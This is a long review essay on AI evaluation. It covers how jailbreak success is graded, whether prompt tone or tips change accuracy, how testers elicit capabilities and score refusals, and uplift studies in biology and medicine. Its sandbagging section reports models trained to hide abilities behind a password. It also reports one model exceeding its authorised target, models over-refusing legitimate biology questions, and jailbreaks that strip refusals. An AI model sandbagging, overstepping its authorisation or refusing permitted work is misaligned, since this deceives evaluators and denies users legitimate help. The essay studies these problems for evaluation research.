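Nguyen and colleagues show how large the error can still be. They tried eight jailbreak methods on three small models. Translation into little-used languages had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when they searched for refusal phrases, and the lowest, 2.7%, when they used a judge that followed Souly's criteria. They read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, which a search for phrases like "I'm sorry" counts as a success.

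A stricter grader isn't always right, however. One of the study's graders gave a fiction-based method a 0% success rate, and another gave it 37%. Nguyen and colleagues had no human ratings of the same replies, so they can't say which was more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders with human ratings and found that the graders differed substantially, even when all six ran on the same underlying model. Replies that neither refuse nor clearly help were the hardest to classify.

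Hobbyists have a similar problem, since many of them judge a jailbreak by whether the model obeys. Souly and colleagues describe a reply that opens with a villain's laugh, calls the request fun and agrees to it, then returns the user's question chopped into pieces. Two earlier grading methods scored it as a complete success. A person who thinks of the model as a captive might well agree, because the reply sounds as if the model has broken free. It is a success if they only wanted a funny screenshot, but other people who see the screenshot may come to believe that the same prompt will get them real information.

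### Please, threats and tips

People hold similar theories about ordinary requests. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 university students use Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*. Almost every student had a strategy for writing prompts, but these often contradicted each other. Some wrote as much as they could because they believed detailed prompts get detailed answers. Others kept their prompts short or split the task into pieces because they believed the chatbot misses details in long prompts. Some wrote as they would to a person.

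The students picked up these ideas mainly through trial and error, but also from friends and social media. None mentioned using advice from the company that made the chatbot. When Copilot gave a poor answer, they often blamed their own wording. Many also believed that the same question would get the same answer later, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed. Someone who believes this has no reason to suspect chance when a reworded question gets a better answer.

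The study didn't measure which strategy worked best, and its sample of 20 students from one university can't show how common each belief is. But contradictory strategies can coexist if a modern chatbot answers most ordinary questions reasonably well whichever strategy a person uses.

Researchers have tested some of the best-known advice. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, 198 very hard science questions. They began each question with "Please" or "I order you" and asked each version 100 times. Averaged over all the questions, the choice rarely made a significant difference. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which got 6.6 percentage points more of the questions right with "Please" when a question counted as right if most of the 100 answers were correct.

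On individual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy could differ greatly between the two openings, by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 attempts at each version, luck can't explain gaps of that size. A student who happened to ask one of these questions could repeat the experiment and keep getting the same result, but she would be wrong to conclude anything about politeness in general. Folk theories can therefore last because of real effects on single questions, as well as lucky streaks like those of the 1,000 novelists.

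There was more support for the more ordinary belief that it helps to tell the model how to format its answer. Without a formatting instruction, the share of questions answered correctly on all 100 tries fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The benefit disappeared when the model only had to answer correctly in most of the tries.

Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported in *Mind Your Tone* that GPT-4o got 84.8% of questions right after a very rude opening and 80.8% after a very polite one. The test had 50 questions, so the gap is two questions. The difference was statistically significant over ten runs, but every run used the same 50 questions. The gap is therefore probably real for those questions but is little evidence about others, as the Wharton results would lead one to expect.

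The same researchers then ran a larger test with 570 questions and four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*). The table shows the percentage each model answered correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Very polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
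| GPT-5 nano | 86.3 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.5 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

GPT-4o no longer did better with very rude prompts than with very polite ones. Ordinary rudeness and threats each helped both OpenAI models slightly and hurt both Gemini models. A user who had learned on ChatGPT that curt prompts work better would have lost two or three points by doing the same with Gemini, but nobody would notice the loss without asking hundreds of questions.

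Tone had a bigger effect on the length of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 1,222 tokens on average after the neutral opening and 2,195 after a polite one. But the neutral opening also asked for a single letter, and the rude one told the model not to add extra text, so these instructions may have affected length more than tone did.

In most other tests, tone had a small and inconsistent effect on accuracy. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts lowered accuracy in a few humanities subjects for GPT and Llama models, but tone had no significant effect on a Gemini model in any subject. In one test from Dobariya and Kumar's second paper called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), only threatening prompts scored significantly lower than neutral ones, by about two points.

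The strongest support for politeness comes from *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), which scored 22,500 replies from five models on qualities such as clarity, depth and readability. Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%. This doesn't contradict the other results, because a reply can be clearer without being more accurate. The best tone also varied by language, with courteous or direct prompts doing best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish.

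Threats had a much larger effect on one very small model. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a version of the Chinese model Qwen with 0.8 billion weights passed all the visible tests in one of 20 runs after a calm prompt, nine after a threat, and ten after a prompt that appealed to a desire for approval. The 20 runs covered only four tasks, with five runs of each, so the result may not hold for other tasks, let alone for the far larger models behind commercial chatbots.

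The theory that chatbots work harder for money also started on social media, with a post claiming that offering a tip improved the answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested offers of between $1 and $1,000, and *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested money among several other incentives. On a small model from the French company Mistral, the promise of money lowered the average performance score from 5.11 to 5.01, and the threat of losing money had no significant effect. Both made the model report higher motivation before the task, but the promise of money made it report lower motivation than usual afterward. A user who relied on the first report would have wrongly concluded that the tip helped.

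Politeness, rudeness and threats each help some models on some tasks, but none helps in general. Offering the Mistral model money gave slightly worse results than offering none. Nearly all these tests measured how well a model answers, but a phrase that has no effect on accuracy could still change how often the model refuses.

Users may be following some of this advice less often. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the later ones had fewer polite phrases and were less likely to spell out what the user wanted done. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users now expect the system to work this out. But the two samples came from different conversations, so the change could also reflect who was using ChatGPT and sharing their chats.

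### What a false theory is good for

When wording matters in ways that nobody can predict, as it did for the Wharton questions, even a false theory can help by keeping people trying new things. Suppose the novelist's 5% success rate is an average across many wordings, of which one in ten works half the time and the rest never work. If she picks one wording and sends it ten times, her chance of getting the scene is about 10%, because she has probably picked one that never works. If she tries ten different wordings once each, her chance is about 40%. Any theory that makes her vary the wording this way would quadruple her chances, even if it is wrong about the rules.

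If every wording has a 5% chance of working, a user has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, whether or not she varies the wording. Variation therefore doesn't hurt her chances, and its only drawback is the time it takes to think of new versions. Similarly, the valve theory of the thermostat was wrong about the mechanism but still led some people to save energy.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues supports part of this argument. They built a program that reworded 766 prompts that had failed in their study, trying up to 100 times for each and using a language model to judge the results. It succeeded with 729 of them, or 95%. But a method with only a 3% chance of success per attempt would also reach 95% after 100 attempts. The experiment had no comparison in which the program resent the same prompts or changed them at random, so it can't show how much of the program's success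 came from the researchers' ideas about which changes work.

A false theory is still a poor way to generate varied prompts if a better way is available. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) tested encouraging "positive thinking" phrases on open models and found that trivial changes in wording could change their scores dramatically. But prompts found by automatic search scored higher than the encouraging phrases, and their results carried over better to new questions.

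Theories can also reduce the variety of prompts people try. People who believe that a certain phrase works tend to keep it in every attempt and change only the rest. The experts in Yu's study copied existing jailbreaks and produced a narrower range of ideas than the novices, who didn't know what was supposed to work. Copying can even make an innocent request fail. If the novelist pastes a well-known jailbreak above her murder scene, a jailbreak detector may block a message that the model would sometimes have answered.

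## How refusals and evaluators' own beliefs distort capability tests

Professional testers also have to work out what a refusal means, and their mistakes matter more than a hobbyist's. Developers and governments use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to decide how strong its safeguards need to be. If a tester mistakes a refusal for inability, a company may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

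A test score records what a model did with one team's prompts, tools and time. Another team might get more out of the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the test result and the result better elicitation would have produced. Nobody can measure it exactly, because that would require knowing the best result anyone could get. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) points out that people have repeatedly brought out unnoticed abilities in models, sometimes long after release.

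The gap matters little to a bank choosing a customer service assistant, since it only needs to know how the product behaves in ordinary use, but safety decisions need an estimate of the most the model could do. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, explains why in its guidelines. Someone may steal the model or retrain it. If the company releases it widely, users will try many approaches the testers never thought of. The developer may also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to get away with when testers actively try to bring the ability out.

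Even a careful estimate depends on assumptions. Evaluators often test for abilities that should appear earlier, rather than the dangerous ability itself. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes how they design stand-in tasks for these earlier abilities and stop development or release if the model succeeds. This works only if enough time passes between the early ability and the dangerous one. A large elicitation gap leaves less of that time to respond, because the model may have had the early ability for months before a test revealed it. A good estimate of the model's own ability also doesn't show how much the model would help a person, which uplift studies measure.

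### Getting more out of a model

The simplest test sends each question once, in plain wording, and marks the reply. But the layout of the question can change the result. Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models, cites 2023 work by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved open models' scores by up to 76 percentage points. That was an extreme case, but Anthropic reported shifts of about five points from details such as an extra space between an option's letter and its text.

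Better prompts and tools usually improve a model's performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists prompts that encourage a model to break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, and scaffolds (software that runs the model repeatedly and feeds the results of each step back to it). AISI says such techniques can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times the computing power. A tester who leaves them out may in effect be measuring a much weaker model.

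Several attempts can succeed where one fails. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in AISI's 2026 tests, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack on an industrial control system. If its true success rate was 30%, a single attempt had a 70% chance of failing, but ten attempts had a 97% chance of including at least one success. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit might have raised the success rate.

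Repeated attempts are most useful to someone who can recognise a success. A hacker can tell when an attack has worked and needs only one success. A person with ten different answers to a chemistry question may not know which is right, so a tester who reports the best of the ten overstates what that person would get.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of a task, and can reveal abilities that no prompt did. METR recommends at least enough fine-tuning for a model to follow instructions and use its tools properly. But with thousands of examples, testers may teach the model a skill it didn't have. The result is useful if someone who stole the model could do the same, but it doesn't describe the model the company is releasing.

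A helpful-only model answers questions that the released version would refuse, so evaluators do much less guessing about what it can do. It may still underperform in less obvious ways. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that training that targets only explicit refusals can leave a model underperforming without disclosing it.

Testers can also switch off the safeguards around a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when a task was difficult or impossible. That test measured obedience rather than skill, but the same setup suits a capability test. A model can still refuse because of its training after the classifiers are switched off, and classifiers can still block a helpful-only model's answers. To estimate the most a model can do, testers need to remove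 both the trained refusals and the classifiers, then work on prompts, tools and repeated attempts.

### Counting refusals

Most outside testers have to use the model as released and decide what to do about its refusals. Suppose a model refuses 30 of the 100 questions on a test and gets 80% of the other 70 right, for 56 correct answers. The tester can report any of three scores, depending on how they treat the refusals.

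| How the tester treats the 30 refusals | Reported score |
|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 56% |
| As if the questions weren't in the test | 80% |
| As right answers | 86% |

If the model had answered every question, it would have got at least the 56 it did get right and at most those plus the 30 it refused, so its true score is between 56% and 86%. In general, if a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right, its true score is between (1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*. The width of that range is always *r*, however well the model does on the questions it answers.

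The 80% score is accurate only if the refused questions were as easy as the others. Models tend to refuse the questions that sound most dangerous, and those may also be the hardest. If the model would have got 40% of them right, its true score would be 68%. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 70%, the choice of how to mark refusals determines whether this model gets them, and that choice may not appear in the published result.

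METR's guidelines treat an ethical refusal as a "spurious" failure, meaning it is easy to fix and unrelated to ability. The tester can remove the cause and rerun the task, work around the refusal so the model can continue, or count the task as a success. Counting refusals as successes gives the 86%, which probably overstates the model's ability. Overestimating is the better error for a safety decision, but it would mislead a hospital that wanted to buy the model. METR adds that testers shouldn't exclude or repeat runs in a way that lowers the total, and regards a significant drop as evidence that someone is gaming the test.

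Asking again can narrow the range if the refusals are partly random. If the model refuses each question 30% of the time, independently on each try, about 2.7% of the questions will still have no answer after three tries. The tester could then score the first answer to each of the other questions and put the true score between about 78% and 81%. If the model refuses the same 30 questions every time, three tries won't narrow the range.

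Refusals can also depend on the tester's account, because OpenAI is stricter with users it considers high-risk. A tester who sends hundreds of questions about cyberattacks in a week could easily look like an attacker, and might report a lower score than a colleague who tested the same model from another account.

The range from 56% to 86% also assumes that the 14 wrong answers were the model's own. If ten of them came from a weaker substitute, as can happen with Claude Fable 5, the model under test might have got all ten right, and its true score could be as high as 96%. A tester can catch this by logging which model wrote each reply. But such a log would not have revealed Anthropic's limit on help with building language models during the period when that limit applied without notice to users.

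### What testers believe about a failure

A model can also fail without refusing, and the tester again needs a theory of the cause. METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. Spurious failures include bugs, such as testing software that cuts off the end of the instructions, and false claims of inability, such as a model saying it can't use the internet when it has a working browser. A tester who believes that claim will wrongly record that the model can't browse, when it only has a bad habit of saying so.

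"Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. METR also recognises "tradeoffs", in which a fix for one task would cause problems on others. For instance, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks.

To tell these apart, METR wants someone to read every run in which the model fell short of the best score. It suggests that a failure of habit is spurious if an attentive non-expert could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. These rules are sensible, but METR calls them informed guesses. The categories are also folk theories, written down by experienced testers for others to criticise. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked that the kinds of failure behave as it expects.

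Testers may also come to rely on one favourite prompt. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tried ten ordinary ways of putting test questions to jailbroken models, such as asking for an explanation before the answer. None was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks, so a tester who used only one would usually have missed the model's best result.

Trying many prompts and reporting only the best score causes the opposite error, overstating what the model can do. With enough prompts, one will do well on a particular set of questions by luck, just as some useless phrases seem to work for novelists. METR's remedy is to develop the prompts and tools on one set of tasks and take the final score from another. A much higher score on the first set suggests that the team has fitted its methods to those tasks. Testers also need to check whether the model saw the answers in training,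 because it could then score well by repeating memorised solutions.

### What academic papers leave out

Readers can allow for weak elicitation only if a paper describes how its authors tested the model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education, coding and other fields, most published between 2022 and April 2026. A language model extracted the details from the abstracts and from the 4,766 available full texts.

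Only 36 of the 3,052 full texts that the audit could judge (1.18%) reported every setting that applied to the model they tested. Most papers (71.9%) described how they prompted the model, but only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools gave details of tool use, and 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. Just 18.4% of papers reported when the test took place, which matters because a company can change a model without changing its name.

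The abstracts were much less cautious. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of them drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. They imagine a paper that tests GPT-4o mini on medical diagnosis without tools or reasoning. Its abstract says that language models fail at diagnosis, and within days a newspaper could report that AI can't diagnose patients. The newspaper's readers would then have a folk theory about what AI can do that came from a reputable source.

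Many papers also test old models. GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, was the most common main model in papers published in the first quarter of 2026. According to the audit, another 185 of that year's 3,868 papers relied on GPT-3.5 or something older. Only 33 of these named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and most of the rest gave only the name "ChatGPT", so readers can't tell which model they tested.

To measure the lag, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one scale. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure depends on their assumption that, when a paper gave no test date, the test took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date and score, the median lag was 3.52 points. Both figures show a lag,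 but its size is uncertain because researchers who record their dates may also be quicker to use new models.

Small losses from poor settings multiply. If nine choices each reduce a model's performance by 10%, it keeps 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its original performance. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of a programming test on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, and estimate that nine downgrades would reduce the score to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that test, and in each comparison the model changed along with the setting. The example shows how losses multiply but doesn't measure the loss in any real paper.

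In the audit, papers with negative conclusions did not test models significantly further behind the best than papers with positive conclusions did, which gives no support to the suspicion that sceptics choose weak models to get gloomy results. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a newer model and better elicitation. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors that includes the exact model, the date, the reasoning mode and the tools.

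### What companies promise and what guides recommend

Developers face the same problem when they decide whether their own models are dangerous. Many publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company had justified that its elicitation was thorough enough to match what a realistic attacker could do. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%.

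The companies did worse on a related criterion, which covered how they account for improvements after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds. Anthropic and Microsoft got the highest score, 50%, and seven of the 12 got 10% or less. A model that passes a test in January may fail it in June, with the same weights, once people have built better tools for it. For this reason, Microsoft promises in its framework to run a new evaluation at least every six months.

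These scores rate only what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company that scored zero may elicit capabilities thoroughly without mentioning it, and one that scored 90% may not fully follow its own policy. Outsiders would have trouble checking, since none of the 12 companies promised to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The leading companies' elicitation scores are still high compared with the overall scores in the assessment, where the median framework got 18% and the best, Anthropic's, got 34%.

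Guides for evaluators go into more detail than the frameworks. METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they have left enough safety margin for gains that better elicitation might bring. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat their score. This directly checks the first team's beliefs, because a large improvement would show that the declaration was wrong. An example protocol from METR (2024) also asks testers to give each task a suitable token budget and number of runs.

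AISI's checklist borrows more from experimental science. It calls for a pilot study and a baseline, which lets testers measure how much a technique added. AISI's researchers report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, which most jailbreak forums don't do. They also try to match the elicitation to the attacker, since a lone amateur and a well-funded group would not get the same results from a model. AISI admits that elicitation is partly a craft and that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

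In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes issued its own guide for outside evaluators. The guide (NAAIMES, 2026) builds on an existing American standards document and adds advice on topics such as elicitation. It is hard to say how much such guidance improves results in practice. The closest thing to a test is having a second team try to beat the first team's results, which METR describes as an ideal.

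### Ability hidden on purpose

So far, the testers' main error has been to underrate a model. Some evaluators also worry that a model might deliberately do badly. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) defines sandbagging as strategically underperforming in an evaluation despite having the ability, and distinguishes it from safety refusals and ordinary failure. A developer could train a model to sandbag so that it passes a safety test, or the behaviour could emerge from training for another purpose.

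A low score looks the same whether the model is sandbagging or can't do the task. To study the difference, researchers train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. With the password it does well, which proves the ability is there. Other people then try to recover the ability without the password.

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, turned this into a contest. One team prepared five versions of the same open model, two that sandbagged and three that didn't. The other team had 160 hours of work to tell them apart, using transcripts, different prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that didn't sandbag, so it classified only one of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

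The accused models had odd habits, such as double negatives, that the first team had planted as decoys. The testers were looking for concealment, so they mistook harmless oddities for signs of it. Reddit users who suspect a shadowban whenever a post gets no response make a similar mistake. The contest was harder than most real evaluations, because the first team was trying to deceive the second. But anyone who studies a model for weeks in search of deception will probably find something strange.

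The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test itself restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability. Training the models on other tasks, or training them not to refuse, didn't work.

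*The Elicitation Game* also found that fine-tuning worked best on password-locked models. Niyigaba and colleagues got more mixed results. They studied models instructed to underperform and models trained to underperform. One type of training disrupts the model's internal processing when there is no password. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right after three kinds of elicitation.

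| Model and how it hid its ability | Five examples in the prompt | Random noise added to the weights | Fine-tuning of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, told to underperform | 73.0 | 56.5 | 63.6 |
| Mistral, told to underperform | 15.6 | 33.0 | 68.1 |
| Mistral, trained with a password | 57.8 | 15.6 | 28.2 |
| Mistral, internal processing disrupted | 26.8 | 0.0 | 58.4 |

Examples in the prompt did best in two rows and fine-tuning in the other two. The first two models scored 27% and 24% before any elicitation, so the examples made the second one do worse. Fine-tuning was also erratic, with results for Qwen varying widely across five runs of the same procedure. Niyigaba and colleagues took their training examples from a general-knowledge test, which may not have suited every hidden skill. Taylor's single demonstration, by contrast, came from the same test the model was failing. The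 technique Niyigaba's group developed, which alters selected parts of the model's internals, did better than fine-tuning in three of these four cases, but it requires access that outside testers seldom have.

All these models hid their ability because someone had told or trained them to. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbagged without such prompting or training might be harder to correct, and that they studied only ten models, on questions with clear right answers. For now they recommend training on a few examples from the test whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. This is good advice because it works without knowing why the score was low. If the score rises after one or two demonstrations, the model almost certainly had more ability than it first showed. If it doesn't, the model is more likely to lack the ability, but the result isn't conclusive.

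### Does a jailbreak reveal the full model?

An outside tester without access to a helpful-only model may try to jailbreak the public one instead. People who think of safety training as a removable filter would expect this to reveal everything the model can do. Testing that expectation requires knowing how well the model performs without restrictions, which is hard to measure on dangerous questions because they rarely come with known correct answers.

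Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved this by making models refuse harmless questions, mostly in mathematics and biology, that they had previously answered. The researchers then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They define the loss as

loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

and count only the questions on which the jailbreak got an answer. A model that went from 90% to 45% would have lost half its ability. In the worst case the loss was 92%, although every one of those replies would have counted as a success for someone who only checked for refusals. Other jailbreaks cost little or nothing, so the ability was still there and the damage came from the jailbreaks themselves. A jailbreak that got more answers was not reliably better at preserving their quality.

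Larger models in the 2025 study lost about as much as smaller ones. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested newer models from Anthropic and found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. The comparison is imperfect because only Opus 4.6 got the extra effort, but losses also tended to shrink across the models in between. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different models and jailbreaks, and the later one took the best result from its ten ways of asking.

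If a model would score 80% without restrictions, a loss of 7.7% lowers its score to about 74%, a loss of 33.1% to about 54%, and a loss of 92% to about 6%. A jailbreak can therefore show that a model has an ability, but a poor answer from a jailbroken model is weak evidence that it lacks that ability. The filter theory is closest to the truth for the strongest models, so the Anthropic researchers advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe.

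The size of the loss also depends on the task. Across all the Claude models, it averaged 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. A tester who had tried only multiple-choice questions would have expected a much smaller loss.

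## Capability tests that depend on human users

A model can have an ability that most people never manage to use. A hospital considering a chatbot for patients needs to know whether patients who use it end up better informed. A government worried about biological weapons needs to know whether a chatbot would let an amateur do things they couldn't do with a search engine. Researchers investigate such questions with uplift studies, which give some people a model and others only the usual tools, then compare how well they do on the same task.

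The score in an uplift study depends on the participant as well as the model, so the participant's beliefs about the model affect the result. A participant who thinks a topic is forbidden may never ask about it. One who takes a refusal as final will stop early, and one who distrusts chatbots may ignore a correct answer.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose 80% of participants ask the model a question, 85% of those keep going until they get an answer, the model answers correctly 90% of the time, and 75% of those who get a correct answer use it (these figures are invented). Then only about 46% of participants (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.75) end up using a correct answer from the model. A researcher who saw only the model's 90% accuracy and the 46% result couldn't tell whether the other participants had been afraid to ask, had given up or had trusted the wrong source.

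### Biology novices with a choice of models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. The study, from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had two groups of participants. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long computer-based task, with or without models.

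The tasks came from eight sets, covering general biology, laboratory practice and biological problems that required code. The longest allowed up to 13 hours. Participants without models could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. The others could use and switch between several models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every half hour, participants submitted their best answer so far and said how confident they were in it.

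Novices with models answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe the first group as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4, which is still a large improvement.

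Novices using language models beat biology experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the written tests, so the comparison favors the novices.

But models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. The table shows average scores on four of the tests.

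| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% |

The novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that people improve on what the model does alone. The study used only 18 questions from the exam, and a few participants found that the questions were available in full online. The researchers stopped collecting answers for that test early.

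On the two tests where models alone scored well above the participants, participants might have done better by copying a good model's answers. In their notes, 80.5% of participants described asking a model for a direct answer at least once, and 83.1% said they had checked a model's output. About half were unsure which model to believe when several disagreed, and some may have asked a weaker model than the one that did best alone.

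Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Distrust may therefore have led some people to miss correct answers, but the researchers did not control how much anyone deferred. People may also have deferred more when a model's answer was clear and convincing, and such answers may be more likely to be right.

### What "little difficulty" with safeguards means

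Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information, which could serve either research or harm, despite the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence that people can easily get round safeguards, because the instructions never asked participants about them. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone, with optional prompts such as when the model had been unhelpful or frustrating. A language model then labelled the notes, and by its labels 10.4% of participants mentioned a struggle with refusals or filters, leaving 89.6% who did not.

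The other 89.6% did not mention any difficulty. Some may never have met a refusal, and others may have got past one too easily to bother reporting it. Someone who avoided a question because she assumed it was forbidden would also count as having had no difficulty.

The labels may be unreliable. The software applied "LLM refusal" to 22.1% of participants in the condition without models, who had no model to refuse them. Either the label covered something else or the software made many mistakes. The percentages for participants with models also fit a total of 77 people (69 out of 77 is 89.6%), although the whole study had only 57, so some people may have been counted more than once.

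Having several models could also make refusals less of an obstacle. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, sent legitimate biology questions to four newer or similar models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. A user who had learned from Claude to expect refusals on biology questions would have been partly right about Claude and wrong about the other two models. In a study like Zhang's, that user could correct the mistake by pasting the same question into another model, without attempting a jailbreak.

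Refusals also affected the scores of models tested without human users. On Zhang's longest task, two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored those refusals as zero.

The study gives good evidence that novices often got less from the models than the models could provide. It can't show how much of the loss came from beliefs about rules, because it did not measure what participants thought was forbidden. The participants were new to biology, but some had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have known more about refusals than most people do.

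### Correct medical advice that people did not use

People can fail to make use of most of a model's ability even when refusals don't seem to be the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios, such as a persistent headache. Participants had to decide how urgently they needed care and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each person used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except those in the control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home.

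Because the team at Oxford also ran the models alone and read the conversations, it could see where correct answers went missing.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks to a participant | About 69% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from participants leaving things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message contained only some of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

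The second drop is larger. Judging by the participants' answers, it seems to have come mainly from trouble choosing among the models' suggestions rather than from distrust. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Beliefs about the chatbot did affect a few people. One accepted its advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another held back some information to test its suggestions against.

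The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models. This is the opposite of Zhang's result, and several differences between the studies could explain it. Most of the control group used search engines or went to sites they trusted, often the National Health Service's, which explain common illnesses in plain language. Specialist questions about virology have no such easy source. Bean and colleagues also used models from 2024 and paid people £2.25 each, while Zhang's participants earned $28 or $50 an hour and had far longer to work. We can't infer from either study how much models help people in general.

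Uplift studies would be much cheaper if software could replace the participants. Bean and colleagues tried this by telling a model to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios. Simulated patients may not share real patients' doubts about what is worth mentioning, so a test that uses them could miss these losses altogether.

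### Eight weeks in a laboratory

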